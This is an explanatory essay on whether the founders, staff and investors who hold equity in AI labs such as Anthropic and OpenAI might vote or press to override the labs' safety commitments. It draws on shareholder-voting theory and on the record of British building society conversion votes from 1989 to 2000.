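# Can the people who hold an AI lab's equity be trusted to vote for its safety mission?

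## Who owns an AI lab's shares, and how they could override its safety mission

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI systems. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The founders of both companies believed that such systems could do grave harm, and they built promises to put safety or the public good ahead of profit into the companies' legal structure. Both companies also needed billions of dollars and highly sought-after engineers, and they secured much of this by giving shares to investors and employees. The value of those shares may fall if the lab keeps its promises, for instance by delaying a model or turning down a profitable use of one.

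An AI lab's equity holders are its founders, current and former employees, and investors who own shares or have a right to receive them later. A mission commitment is a binding rule or public promise that the lab will put safety or public benefit ahead of profit in stated cases. A mission override is a decision by equity holders, by vote or by pressure, that removes or defeats such a commitment.

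### How labs pay their staff in equity

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, explains that start-ups pay in equity largely because they have little else to offer. They lack the cash to pay what scarce workers can demand, and banks seldom lend to firms with such uncertain prospects, so start-ups offer a share of the profits they hope to make later.

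Staff equity comes in several forms. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, normally the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91 when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The public paid $83 a share, so the average option carried a gain of about $80. An old option with such a low fixed price behaves much like a share. If the $83 price halves, its holder loses about half the gain, while the holder of a recent option priced at $80 loses all of it. Two colleagues doing the same job can therefore have quite different reasons to fear a fall in the price, depending on when they received their options.

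Employees pay nothing for restricted shares or restricted stock units. The company gives them a share, or promises one, on condition that they stay for a set time. Employees earn most equity pay gradually, commonly over four years, in a process called vesting. Someone who leaves after two years typically forfeits whatever hasn't vested.

For years OpenAI used its own form of equity. It began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary, where it gave staff profit participation units, which were rights to part of the subsidiary's future profits. It also capped what holders could earn, limiting investors to at most a hundred times their investment. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps do much for safety, because large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons that a profit cap does not affect. A holder with little to gain from future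 growth may also oppose anything that lowers the company's present value, including spending on stricter safety standards that would pay off only later. OpenAI has since abandoned the capped structure.

Shares in a private company don't trade on an open market, so staff usually sell them through a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges with chosen buyers. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff sold equity to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. The staff's holdings had nearly tripled in value on paper. Management decides when such a sale happens and who may take part, and the buyer can back out of the deal.

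A stock market listing ends that dependence. Employees can then sell vested shares when they like, subject to insider trading rules and the waiting period that usually follows a listing. If they sell and spread the money over other investments, they have less to gain or lose from the lab's next decision. Those who keep their shares see a price every trading day, and news of a delayed model can change their wealth within minutes. Existing holders had hardly begun selling when Anthropic listed. They supplied fewer than 24 million of the 980 million shares on offer (Anthropic, 2026).

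### How much they hold

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity at the listing, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That fits the filing, in which 1.8 billion options and about 1.1 billion other awards come to about $235 billion at $83 a share. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $430 billion, probably because it includes the founders' shares. Anthropic has seven founders, and each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the founders' shares and the staff's awards together come to roughly $440 billion.

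The average holding is about $44 million ($232 billion divided by 5,300 employees), but few employees hold close to that amount. Cameron cites outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026), published on the morning of the listing, put the number above $100 million at 400 or more. If the estimate of 2,800 is right, a little over half the staff hold more than $10 million, and the typical holding is much closer to $10 million than to $44 million. These are paper values, and some of the awards have presumably not vested.

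These figures still give an idea of how much staff and founders could lose from a costly safety decision. If one cut the closing price by 10%, the staff together would lose about $28 billion. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million, and a founder would lose more than $2 billion. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to protect the price, but a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a financial reason to care about it.

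OpenAI is still private and has no comparable public filing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*, expects it to list in 2027. The 2024 tender offer gives a valuation of the whole company but not the size of any one employee's stake, and it is too old to be used to estimate current holdings.

Outside investors also own large stakes. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that Google held about 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026 and was limited by contract to 15%. Amazon's limit is 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

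### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company that OpenAI has also adopted for its business. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the shareholders. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic defines that benefit in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to list its shares, as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

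The public benefit corporation form allows directors to favour safety more than it obliges them to. Members of the public cannot sue if directors strike the balance badly. Shareholders can, but they are the people least likely to object when directors favour profit, and judges defer to directors who act with care and without a conflict of interest. Weiss adds that directors of an ordinary company already have wide freedom to favour safety, provided they can plausibly tie it to the company's long-term value. A great deal therefore depends on who chooses the directors and who can put pressure on them. Anthropic lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose most of its board.

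### Three routes to an override

Shareholders can override a lab's safety mission most directly through a formal vote. They can elect different directors, approve a sale of the company or amend the charter, and where the rules allow it, they can remove the safeguard protecting the mission. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and other employees hold a special class of share that carries a vote only on "certain limited matters", though those may be important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

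Staff can also threaten to leave together. The board keeps its legal powers, but it must then choose between its commitment to the safety mission and the company's survival. Weiss argues that even overseers whose interests match the public's may give way if the alternative is to watch the company fail. Employees don't need shares to make this threat, but shares give them a motive. Shares also make the threat expensive to carry out, because employees who leave forfeit their unvested awards and reduce the value of their vested ones. The threat is most believable when a rival employer is ready to compensate them for the loss, or when they think the board has already destroyed the value of their equity.

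The least visible way to override the mission is to stay silent about a known risk. If an engineer sees an alarming test result and tells nobody, the directors can't act on it. This is an override only in a loose sense, since no group decides anything, but the safety commitment still fails, and one person may be enough to cause that. Weiss notes that outside directors tend to know less about the product than insiders do. These directors, who have the least money at stake, therefore depend most on what the staff tell them.

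The routes are open to different people. The table shows roughly how they fall at Anthropic since its listing.

| Equity holder | Formal vote | Threat to leave | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Strong | Strong | Strong, since they run the company |
| Current employees | Narrow, on limited matters | Strong if many act together | Strong, since they see the systems first |
| Former employees | Weak, as ordinary shareholders | None | Some, about what they saw before leaving |
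| Financial investors | Weak | None, though they can refuse new money | Weak, since few see internal work |
| Amazon and Google | Almost none | None, though they can use their hold over computing power | Some, as close business partners |

Ordinary shareholders have the least influence. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of a vote.

### The superstakeholder argument

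*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* turns this pattern into a general criticism of the labs. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. In their account, the pressure comes from shareholders. Boards fear a takeover by someone who promises higher profits, and believe the law obliges them to maximize the share price. A founder who wants to protect a mission should therefore move power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

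The chapter objects that the labs then gave equity to people with far more leverage than any shareholder. It calls them superstakeholders: employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. A dissatisfied shareholder can sell, but dissatisfied engineers or a supplier of computing power can stop the work. Equity also makes employees more willing to gamble. Workers on a salary alone tend to prefer a cautious company, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares let them profit from the success too, and skilled AI developers have little to fear from a failure because they could find another job in days.

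The chapter's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. At the time, outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of staff shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. The chapter infers that the employees were partly motivated by money, but notes that this is speculation.

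The argument that employees have leverage over the board looks sound, whatever their motives were. The argument about their motives is weaker. Employees who can force a board to drop a commitment can also force it to keep one, so the theory needs a further reason to think they would use that power mainly for profit. The wealth at stake is one such reason, but the theory still needs evidence of how much it sways them.

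Circumstances have also changed since 2025. The chapter describes private companies that were short of cash and whose staff could rarely sell their shares. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has since raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, so it could pay staff much more in cash. But it would have to compete for staff with rivals that offer shares, and its current staff would keep the equity they already hold.

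### Why the evidence is indirect

The natural test would be how lab employees vote on a safety commitment when their own money is at stake, but few, if any, binding votes of that kind are on public record. Anthropic's employees received their special voting shares only with the November 2026 listing, so they have had almost no time to use them. Two months before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

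The closest thing to a precedent came at about the same time, when Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shareholders presumably agreed, since the company listed with that structure in place. But the proposal was about who should hold power, and shareholders didn't have to give up a payout whichever way they voted.

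The remaining evidence comes from comparisons, none of them a close match. Members of British building societies, which are savings and mortgage firms owned by their customers, voted on whether to turn them into banks in return for cash or free shares. Employee-owners in other industries have voted on whether to sell their companies. Experimenters have paid people to vote against their principles, and lab staff have sometimes acted in public when safety and money conflicted. Building society members had far less to gain than an Anthropic engineer, and they could not cripple the society by walking out. OpenAI's staff in 2023 had a lot of money at stake and could cripple the company by leaving, but they also had loyalties, grievances and only a few frantic days to decide.

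## The theory of voting with a financial stake

An owner who votes on a mission override has several things to weigh: the money she would gain, whatever she would lose, the harm to other people, and how it would feel to take one side or the other. A short formula combines them. She backs the override if

p(W − L − aH) + e > 0

W is the payout she receives if the override passes. L is the value of the private benefits she loses, such as the better interest rates that a building society pays its members. H is the harm to other people, minus anything they gain, and a is the weight she gives to it, which is 0 if she cares nothing for others and 1 if she values a stranger's pound as much as her own. p is the chance that her vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result. e is the expressive value of backing the override, meaning the satisfaction of taking that side whatever happens. It is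 negative if backing the override feels wrong, and positive if it feels like a blow against a complacent board.

Because p multiplies everything inside the brackets, a smaller chance of changing the result reduces the weight of the money and the concern for others in the same proportion. This doesn't change which of the two is stronger, but it makes both weaker relative to e, which the voter gets for certain. When p is tiny, a faint feeling about which side is right can outweigh a large payout, so expressive voting should matter most in large electorates.

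Feelings dominate voting in a large electorate only if voters think the harm to others is modest or give it little weight. One voter's payout stays the same size however many people vote, but the harm to others can be enormous. If someone believes that an override could hurt millions of people, that harm may still count heavily in their decision, even after they multiply it by the weight they give to others and by a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote.

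A tiny p also makes it puzzling that anyone votes, since voting takes time. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) notes that some writers call this the voting paradox. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, suggest that people vote partly because they care how the result affects others. They also cite evidence from small shareholders that is consistent with "consumption benefits from voting", which is roughly what e stands for. A study of individual shareholders, summarized in *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024), found that they were more likely to vote if they had larger holdings or expected to gain more from the result.

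### A saver and a lab employee

In an illustrative example, a building society offers a saver £1,500 if its members vote to turn it into a bank. The bank would pay her £40 a year less in interest. If she expects to keep her savings there for ten years and discounts future money at 5% a year, the lost interest is worth about £310 today, so she gains about £1,190 overall. Even without discounting, she would have to stay for more than 37 years before the lost interest exceeded the payout.

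Suppose that a million members vote, and that she thinks the number in favour is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band ten percentage points wide around the required majority. The band contains 100,000 possible counts, and her vote is pivotal at only one of them, so p is 1 in 100,000. Her £1,190 gain multiplied by that chance is about 1.2 pence. If she would pay two pence to avoid feeling disloyal, she should vote against the conversion. Annoyance with the society's managers could also outweigh so small an expected gain and decide her vote.

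The second voter is an employee with $3 million of shares in a lab worth $1 trillion. The staff are voting on whether to strike down a proposed safety measure that would cut the share price by 10%. Her W is the $300,000 she would lose if the measure stands. If 5,000 employees have one vote each, and the result is uncertain over the same ten-point band, the chance p that her vote decides it is 1 in 500, so voting for the measure has an expected cost to her of $600. Someone who joined the lab because of its mission might well give up $600 to vote with her conscience, but that is a real cost, whereas the saver's was almost nothing.

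For a founder, the expressive term hardly matters. If seven people decide by majority, and the other six are as likely to vote one way as the other, the probability p that a member's vote is pivotal is nearly a third. An Anthropic founder would lose roughly $2.3 billion if the first day's closing price fell by 10%, and multiplying that by p still leaves about $700 million. The founder's vote then depends on how much harm to others they expect and how they weigh it against the money.

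### Shareholders who care about more than money

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good causes to their shareholders, who can give away their dividends. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that reasoning for charity but reject it when a company's profit can't be separated from the damage it does. Shareholders can't use dividends to undo a mass shooting carried out with ammunition magazines the company sold. By the same logic, an AI lab's shareholders couldn't use dividends to recall a dangerous model that outsiders had already copied.

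Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders vote as if their own vote will decide the outcome, since a vote matters only when it does. In the formula, they set p to 1 and e to 0. In their example, a company can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage, or earn $100 and cause none. The clean choice is better for society, because $150 minus $60 is only $90. It gives up $50 of profit to avoid $60 of harm, so a shareholder votes for it if she gives the harm more than five-sixths of the weight she gives her own money. If the pollution did only $50 of harm, any shareholder who gave others less than full weight would vote for the profit. The windfall of cash or free shares that members receive when their society converts is close to that case. It mostly moves money from future members to present ones, so even a fairly generous member may see little harm in it on balance.

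The same shareholders may behave differently when someone offers to buy them out. Suppose they have chosen the clean option, so the company is worth $100, and a bidder who intends to pollute offers the equivalent of $120 for all the shares. If he wins, he will force anyone who refused to sell at the equivalent of $110. Each small shareholder reasons that her own sale won't decide the outcome. If the bid fails, she can buy back in at $100, and if it succeeds, she has avoided the lower price. Everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid. This is called amoral drift, a concept the Harvard chapter later applied to AI labs. The reverse bid doesn't work, because a buyer who wanted to clean up a polluting company would have to pay $150 for it and then reduce its value to $100.

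Hart and Zingales add that US courts have since made such two-price offers difficult, and that the takeover defences known as poison pills effectively force a bidder to win a vote. The drift now depends mainly on what directors and fund managers believe about their legal duties. Anthropic's shareholders face little risk from a hostile bid while the founders hold a majority of the votes. The reasoning still applies to staff decisions made without a vote. An engineer deciding whether to sign a petition, or whether to speak up about a test result, can also tell herself that her choice won't settle the matter.

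In their later work with Broccardo, Hart and Zingales changed an assumption that matters a great deal for labs. In 2017 they assumed that shareholders feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their holdings, so someone with a millionth of the shares would count only a millionth of the damage. Broccardo and colleagues call this assumption ad hoc and drop it. In their model, a voter weighs her small share of the cost against the full net benefit to everyone else.

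They illustrate the difference this makes with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 it could have burned PFOA, a toxic waste product, for $19 million, but it chose to release it into the Ohio River, causing an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company. The calculation is hypothetical because there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. The table compares it with the lab example, which assumes that the safety measure costs shareholders a total of $100 billion and spares the rest of the world $150 billion of harm. The last column shows how much others must gain before the voter would give up $1. The lower the figure, the more the voter has to care about others.

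| Voter | Personal cost | Net gain to everyone else | Gain to others she must value at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont investor with $500,000 spread across the US market | $0.19 | $331 million | $1.7 billion |
| Family with 20% of DuPont | $3.8 million | $335 million | $88 |
| Lab employee with $3 million in shares | $300,000 | $50 billion | $167,000 |
| Lab founder with $23 billion in shares | $2.3 billion | $52 billion | $23 |

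If this is how people think, the employee needs only slight concern for others to vote for the safety measure, while the founder needs much more. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that a vote produces the best result for society whenever most shareholders are even slightly responsible, and that large shareholders may be a danger because they put too much weight on profit. Under the 2017 assumption, the employee looks much less reliable, because she and the founder would both have to give harm to others two-thirds of the weight they give their own money. Whether staff can be trusted with such a vote depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth. Real people probably fall between the two, since few care a thousand times more about a harm a thousand times larger.

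Votes by ordinary shareholders offer some support for the optimistic view. In the 2021 US shareholder meeting season, 20% of environmental and social proposals won a majority, up from 3% in 2016. Hart and Zingales argue in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) that support for proposals that may lower the share price is hard to explain if shareholders want only money. But funds hold most shares and cast most of the votes, and when a fund manager votes for a cleaner company, any loss falls mainly on the fund's investors.

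*Exit versus Voice* also compares voting with selling shares. When responsible investors sell a polluter's shares, other investors buy them at a slightly lower price, so the sale puts little pressure on the company. Unless the most responsible investors care enough to bear about three-quarters of the clean-up cost themselves, the model's only stable outcome is that nobody sells and no company cleans up. Workers who refuse to work for a polluter are more likely to succeed than consumers who boycott its products if staff are harder to replace than customers, as highly qualified staff may be. If enough workers refuse, a company with few rivals for their labour may give way at no cost to them. Lab engineers are harder to replace than most workers, but they could use the same power to defeat a safety measure.

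### Why owners agree most easily about money

Voters can also end up favouring money because it is hard for them to agree on anything else. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann defines owners as the people who have both the right to control a firm and the right to its net earnings. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) points out that when a firm has many owners, their interests are nearly always very similar. Farmers' marketing cooperatives usually handle a single crop, although handling several would spread the risk. Many leading law firms once divided their profits strictly by age, apparently to avoid arguments over who deserved more.

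Hansmann attributes the pattern to the difficulty of deciding things together. Owners with different interests spend time forming coalitions and may still choose badly. A majority vote produces the result the median owner prefers, even if a minority has far more to lose, and owners who are better informed or control the agenda can tilt the outcome in their favour. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, concludes that employee ownership works well where the employees in control have very similar interests.

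Nearly all of a lab's equity holders gain when its share price rises. They may all care about safety too, but disagree about which risks are real and what a particular delay would achieve. Someone who proposes dropping a costly safety rule can therefore appeal to an interest that nearly all of them share, while the rule's defenders have to persuade them about disputed facts.

Building societies are mutuals, meaning that their customers own them, and their reserves were a further weakness. The reserves had built up over 150 years to a reported £16 billion by the mid-1990s. *Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) uses Hansmann's theory to explain why the members left this money alone for so long. Before 1986 it was very hard for them to get it. One legal route to dissolving a society required the signatures of three-quarters of the members, who together had to hold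 two-thirds of the shares. The Building Societies Act 1986 then allowed members to convert a society into a company and share out part of its reserves. Many of the people who had built up the reserves had died or left, and future members had no vote, so the present members could divide money that they had mostly not contributed.

Cook and colleagues cite a study of American life insurers which suggests that the size of such a reserve matters. Mutual insurers that converted had significantly larger surpluses, relative to their assets, than those that did not. People may convert mutuals to get at the money, though a well-funded insurer may also find it easier to convert.

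Members who expect to leave soon have the least reason to refuse conversion, because L in the formula grows with each year a member stays. Cook and colleagues report an estimate that a typical mortgage borrower would be worse off after about four years, once higher interest charges had used up the windfall. A borrower about to repay her loan therefore gains from conversion while one with twenty years left loses, yet their votes count equally. At a lab, an employee who plans to sell next month cares about next month's price, while a colleague whose shares vest over four years also has to worry about an accident in the third year.

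One remedy is to give control to people who can't profit from an override. Hansmann observes that a nonprofit's managers can't pocket the proceeds of selling its business to a commercial firm, so they may not sell even when a sale would be efficient. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies on the same separation of money from control. Investors have reason to dislike this separation. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, see a deep conflict in labs that raise billions from investors who want profit and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. They think the risk to investors can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of them a "kill switch" to remove the guardians.

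### Four conditions to test against the evidence

The formula and the theory of ownership suggest that overrides should be more likely under four conditions.

Voters should be more willing to override a mission when the payout is large and certain. A society can name the sum it will pay, but a forecast that a safety measure will cost 10% of the share price may be wrong, so employees should discount it. Even a large sum may not decide the vote. Adam Smith doubted that the Quakers would have voted to free their slaves if they had owned many, but Broccardo and colleagues quote historical research by Pack and Dimand, which found that Philadelphia's Quakers made "a substantial financial sacrifice" when they did so.

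The outcome should also depend on who votes, with an override more likely if many voters joined for the money or are about to leave. The voting rule determines which voters are decisive. Under a simple majority, the median voter decides. An override that needs 75% can pass without the quarter most committed to the mission, but only if everyone else supports it. Where votes are proportional to shares, the largest holders have the most influence, and by Broccardo and colleagues' reasoning they need the strongest concern for others to resist an override.

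Leaders can influence the vote through their recommendation. A member whose vote is very unlikely to change the result has little reason to study the question, so she may trust the board. A recommendation can change what she believes about W and H, and can make one side feel respectable. But leaders have their own interests. Cook and colleagues list higher pay, greater status and five years' protection from takeover among building society managers' reasons for wanting to convert.

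Finally, voters should be more reluctant if the harm affects them too, because they count their own losses in full, as part of L, but harm to others only at the weight a. That weight is probably lower for people more distant from them. Broccardo and colleagues note that people tend to care more about their own community than about the rest of the world. A lab employee may find it easier to picture colleagues losing their savings than strangers suffering from a failure that may never happen.

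### How a lab vote differs from a windfall vote

Lab staff own their stake before anyone proposes a vote, whereas a building society member receives her windfall only if the conversion goes through. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* reports that Altman wrote to OpenAI's employees in May 2025 that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". When such employees vote on a costly safety measure, they are deciding whether to accept a loss. People generally feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size, so the prospect of losing $300,000 may influence them more than a windfall of the same amount would. But they can reduce the conflict by selling some shares and spreading the money across other companies, which a member of a mutual cannot do.

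Safety may also protect the value of the stake. Suppose a serious accident would destroy 80% of a lab's value, and a safety measure reduces the chance of one by 15 percentage points. The measure is then worth 12% of the share price, more than the 10% it costs, and a purely selfish shareholder should vote for it. If investors already understood this, the price would not fall by 10%. But staff may know about dangers that the market has missed, so they could be better guardians than outside investors even if they cared only about money, provided they expected to hold their shares for long enough.

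The harm is harder to judge than in a windfall vote, where members can compare interest rates. A lab employee has to estimate the chance of an accident that may have no precedent, and she has a financial reason to estimate low. She can also tell herself that a rival will build the same system anyway. Hart and Zingales raise this problem for a company with one dirty competitor. If the company's shareholders choose the clean option, they may lose the market to the competitor and so cause more pollution than they prevent. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would otherwise do.

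A conversion is also normally final, whereas a lab can vote on its safety rules repeatedly. A mission commitment that survives one vote may fail the next, after the share price has risen or the staff have changed. There may also be no vote at all, in which case employees can keep their shares and still think well of themselves, because they never have to face the question. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half the participants preferred to avoid a situation where they had to decide whether to share money. A formal vote makes that kind of evasion harder because each voter has to take a side.

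## How members of British mutuals voted when offered a payout

Between 1989 and 2000, the members of ten British building societies voted to give up mutual ownership, and the societies became banks or parts of banks. Most members received free shares or cash that they would have gone without if the vote had failed. *Carpetbaggers and Credit Unions* (Dayson, 2002) puts the total paid out between 1994 and 1998 at more than £30 billion, and cites an estimate that a third of the British population gained at least £1,000 each. The purpose these members gave up was modest compared with an AI lab's safety mission. A building society existed to provide cheap mortgages and safe savings to its current and future members.

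### What the 1986 Act required

Under the Building Societies Act 1986, a society that wanted to transfer its business to a company had to win two votes. Savers, whom the law treats as a society's shareholders, had to approve one resolution by at least 75% of those voting. Borrowers had to approve the other by a simple majority, so they could block a conversion even though savers outnumbered them by about five to one.

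The Act also set a turnout rule for savers, which depended on whether the society was transferring its business to a newly formed company or an existing one. If the company was newly formed, at least 20% of eligible savers had to vote. HM Treasury's *The Building Societies (Transfer Resolutions) Order 1997* (1997) raised that to 50% from December 1997. If the company already existed, half of all eligible savers had to vote in favour, unless the supporters held 90% of the society's shares by value, so not voting in effect counted as a no. The Halifax, the largest society, seems to have faced this stricter test, because it moved its business into an existing subsidiary.

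Only a board could start a conversion. The PRA Rulebook's *Transfer Procedures*, a regulator's guide for societies, explains that the Act provides only for transfers that the board has agreed and recommended. The board had to tell members which other options it had considered and why it preferred to convert. The regulator checked that members had the facts, but it could not block a conversion on the grounds that the idea was bad or the terms were unfair. Members who wanted a conversion could put a motion to the annual meeting if they collected 50 signatures, and a simple majority would pass it, but the motion did not bind the board.

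Cook and colleagues report that when the Act was new, observers expected a handful of societies to convert, if any did.

### The votes that boards recommended

Abbey National, then the second-largest society, was the first to convert, in 1989. Its board offered each qualifying member 100 free shares priced at 130p. Abbey Members Against Flotation recruited 1,405 supporters, but the board refused to send out its literature or give it a platform. Savers backed conversion by almost nine to one. Dayson points out that the same group did better when it ran candidates for the board, because Abbey then sent members the candidates' statements. The board's candidates won that election by only three to one. No free shares depended on the election, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but it looks as though some members hesitated once they had read the other side's arguments.

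In 1995 Lloyds Bank bought the Cheltenham & Gloucester for £1.8 billion, and the average payout was about £2,200. A court had ruled that the cash could go only to savers who had been members for at least two years, and some of those excluded joined a campaign against the sale. About a thousand members came to a meeting that March, where they jeered and slow-handclapped the directors. The protesters won the vote in the hall, but the board defeated them with proxy votes from absent members. A week later the membership approved the sale by a large majority.

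People also learned from the sale that membership was worth money. According to Dayson, only 3% of Halifax members in a private 1992 poll knew their rights as owners, compared with 75% after the Cheltenham & Gloucester deal.

The table lists the main votes. Turnout and support are for savers where the figures separate them from borrowers, and windfalls are averages unless marked otherwise. The turnout shown for the Alliance & Leicester and the Woolwich is only the legal minimum.

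| Society and date | Turnout | In favour | Windfall | Board's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National, 1989 | 65% | 89.5% (borrowers 90.7%) | £130 | For |
| Alliance & Leicester, 1996 | At least 20% | 95% | About £1,355 | For |
| Woolwich, February 1997 | At least 20% | 95% | At least £850 forecast, about £1,500 received | For |
| Halifax, February 1997 | 76% | 98% | £1,300 forecast, about £2,500 received | For |
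| Nationwide, July 1998 (members' motion) | About 43% | 49.2% | About £2,000 forecast | Against |
| Birmingham Midshires, December 1998 | About 73% | 95% (borrowers 94%) | £400 for most, £1,250 for long-standing savers | For |
| Bradford & Bingley, April 1999 (members' motion) | Over 60% | 62% | £1,000 to £2,000 forecast | Against |
| Bradford & Bingley, July 2000 | Nearly 1.6 million savers | 94.5% (borrowers 89.5%) | £647 to £815 forecast, £610 received | For |

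Treanor (1997) reported in *Green light for pounds 12bn Halifax stock flotation* that 5.15 million of the Halifax's 6.9 million eligible savers voted for conversion and 110,000 voted against. About three-quarters of eligible savers, including those who did not vote, therefore chose to become shareholders in a bank. Birmingham Midshires savers also voted heavily for a sale to the Halifax, by 525,000 to 25,000, according to Verity (1998) in *Midshires members vote for takeover*.

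Most of the windfall values come from The Independent's *Who shares in the great pay-out?* (1999). Dayson gives a higher figure for the Woolwich, £2,418. The forecasts matter more than the final values in explaining the votes, because members voted before anyone knew the share price, and bank shares rose sharply during 1997.

When the board recommended conversion, the size of the payout hardly affected the majority. Abbey's members expected £130 each and Halifax's expected ten times as much, yet support differed by only eight or nine percentage points. Even with the smaller payout, support was near 90%, which left little room for a larger one to raise it.

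Opponents often dominated the meetings. *Conversion of Woolwich wins 95% backing* (Cicutti, 1997) describes members applauding speeches against the flotation after postal votes had settled it. At the Halifax meeting, a member from Scarborough called the result "the triumph of selfish, short-term individualism over collective community concern".

### Nationwide, 1998

After the Halifax left, Nationwide was the largest remaining society, and its board wanted to stay mutual. In July 1997 Michael Hardern, a freelance butler, and four allies stood for election to the board, promising members payouts like those at the converting societies. Hardern was the best known of the carpetbaggers, people who joined mutuals to receive a windfall or campaigned for one. He and his allies averaged about 350,000 votes each, against 950,000 for the board's candidates (Cicutti, 1997, *Nationwide carpetbaggers sent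 packing*).

Rejecting the rebels made financial sense for some members and not for others. Cicutti (1997), in *They voted no to pounds 2,000. Why?*, compared Nationwide's rates with its rivals'. Over the previous year, a £50,000 mortgage had cost about £170 less at Nationwide than at the Halifax, and a long-term borrower might save up to £4,000. Savers had much less to gain. Experts thought a member with £10,000 in savings was unlikely to make up for £1,000 of free shares through better rates, even after 40 years, and the average balance was only £2,000. Many savers who voted for the board were therefore turning down money. Cicutti adds that branch staff, many of whom feared for their jobs, had pressed members hard to support the board.

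In 1998 Hardern stood for the board again and proposed a motion to convert the society. Nationwide had spent the year cutting charges and improving its rates. The Independent reported that it was charging 8.1% on variable mortgages when most converted societies charged 8.7%. Nationwide calculated that a gap of half a percentage point saved someone with a £50,000 mortgage £250 a year. At that rate, the savings would take eight years to match a windfall of £2,000, the figure in The Irish Times' *Nationwide members back board and remain a mutual*. The campaigners had at one point proposed only £500, which the savings would match in two years.

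That July, members rejected conversion by 33,700 votes, with 1,135,587 against and 1,101,887 in favour, according to *Nationwide ballot*, an online discussion that quotes the BBC's report of the count. Dayson's figure for the votes against is ten higher. Nearly three million members did not vote. The motion would have passed if about 17,000 opponents had voted the other way, so minor features of the campaign could have affected the result. Hardern accused branch staff of helping members with their ballot papers, and the society extended the voting by a day shortly before it was due to close.

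Hardern's conduct may have saved the board. The Independent's *It's still too soon to write off the remaining mutual societies completely* gives some credence to the theory that his publicity stunts and changes of mind increased the vote against him. Members rejected the carpetbaggers' candidates by 60% to 40% in the same ballot, so roughly one voter in ten seems to have wanted the conversion but not the candidates who backed it.

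If the motion had passed, Nationwide's board would still have had to propose a conversion and win the support of 75% of voting savers and a majority of borrowers. Press accounts nevertheless treated the 33,700-vote margin as all that kept Nationwide off the stock market. It was less clear whether a board could resist conversion after losing such a vote, and Bradford & Bingley's board had to decide that the following year.

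### Bradford & Bingley, 1999

Stephen Major, a plumber from Lisburn in Northern Ireland, ran a much quieter campaign. Early in 1999, with the backing of about 70 members, he put forward a motion calling on Bradford & Bingley to become a company and hand out shares. The motion suggested a payout of about £2,000 per member, while analysts in the City of London expected about £1,000. The board opposed him, closed the society to new savers and spent £5 million persuading members to vote no.

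On the day before the announcement, The Independent's *Building societies' hat-trick* reported, citing unnamed people in the industry, that the board had won, with about 54% of votes against conversion. Even Major said he had given up hope. Verity (1999), in *Turnout raises B&B hopes in ballot*, still expected a close result, but quoted a specialist who thought the high turnout favoured the board, because committed carpetbaggers would vote in any case, so a large turnout meant that ordinary loyal members had voted too.

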